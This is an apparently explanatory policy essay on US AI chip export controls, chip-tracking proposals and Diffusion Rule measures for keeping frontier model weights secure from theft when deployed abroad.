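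The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by directing the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, such as through rented servers.

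The Commerce Department will largely determine how strict the Chip Security Act is. The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is only the company's word, which proves little if the company is a front for smugglers. The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though he admits they never put this in writing.

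According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This suggests that at least some tracking is practical.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticises the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones, and that it gives the department up to a year after the law passes to require the security measures. The second objection is strong, because smugglers can move a lot of chips in a year. Surprise matters less when inspectors are counting chips, as with missiles, than it would if the operator were hiding something on the site, such as servers it was running for a banned customer.

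### Copied model weights

A militia with a stolen tank needs parts to keep it running and could in principle return it. When someone copies a model's weights, nothing goes missing from anyone's inventory. The copy needs no maintenance from the developer, and its holder can make as many more as it likes. If a partner returns one copy, the supplier has no way to know whether others exist.

Whoever holds the copy may also train it further. This can alter the model's behaviour, including its refusal to do certain things, and the new file will no longer match the original's digital fingerprint. The Diffusion Rule extended its controls to versions modified abroad, for example by further training, which gave the government a legal claim over those copies but no way to find them.

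A stolen model loses some of its value as better ones appear. The Diffusion Rule allowed for this by exempting models no more capable than the best one whose weights anyone could download. But a thief may need the model for only a few weeks, for example to search for unpatched flaws in software used by hospitals and power companies.

Because recovery is unrealistic, almost all the protection has to come before any loss. Hosted access is the most reliable option because the partner never holds the weights. The partner may object that it could be cut off in a crisis, as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June 2026, when US officials worried that models might reach hostile intelligence services.

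A supplier could compromise by running the model in its own secure data centre in the partner's country. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed advanced weights in the Gulf on roughly these terms, if a company from the United States or one of the 18 favoured countries owned or ran the site and met the security standards. The supplier's staff would control the machines that held the model, even though the machines would be close to the partner's officials. The partner government could still seize the building, so the supplier would need a plan to make the weights unusable if that happened.

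The rule also required the data centre to keep the weights on dedicated machines that no other organisation used, log how people used the model and vet anyone with unescorted access to the site. The data centre also had to limit how much information could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough to carry out all the weights within six months had to go through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, which let staff send questions and receive answers but not open the underlying files. If the weights filled one terabyte, that threshold would be about 63 kilobytes a second, much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

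These measures make theft harder but do not rule it out. An insider may have legitimate access, and a capable intelligence service may find a weakness that nobody considered. If the partner insists on running the model on its own network, the supplier can limit the damage by providing a smaller or more specialised model, such as one that translates documents but is poor at finding software flaws. The supplier should choose that model assuming that someone unauthorised will eventually obtain a copy.
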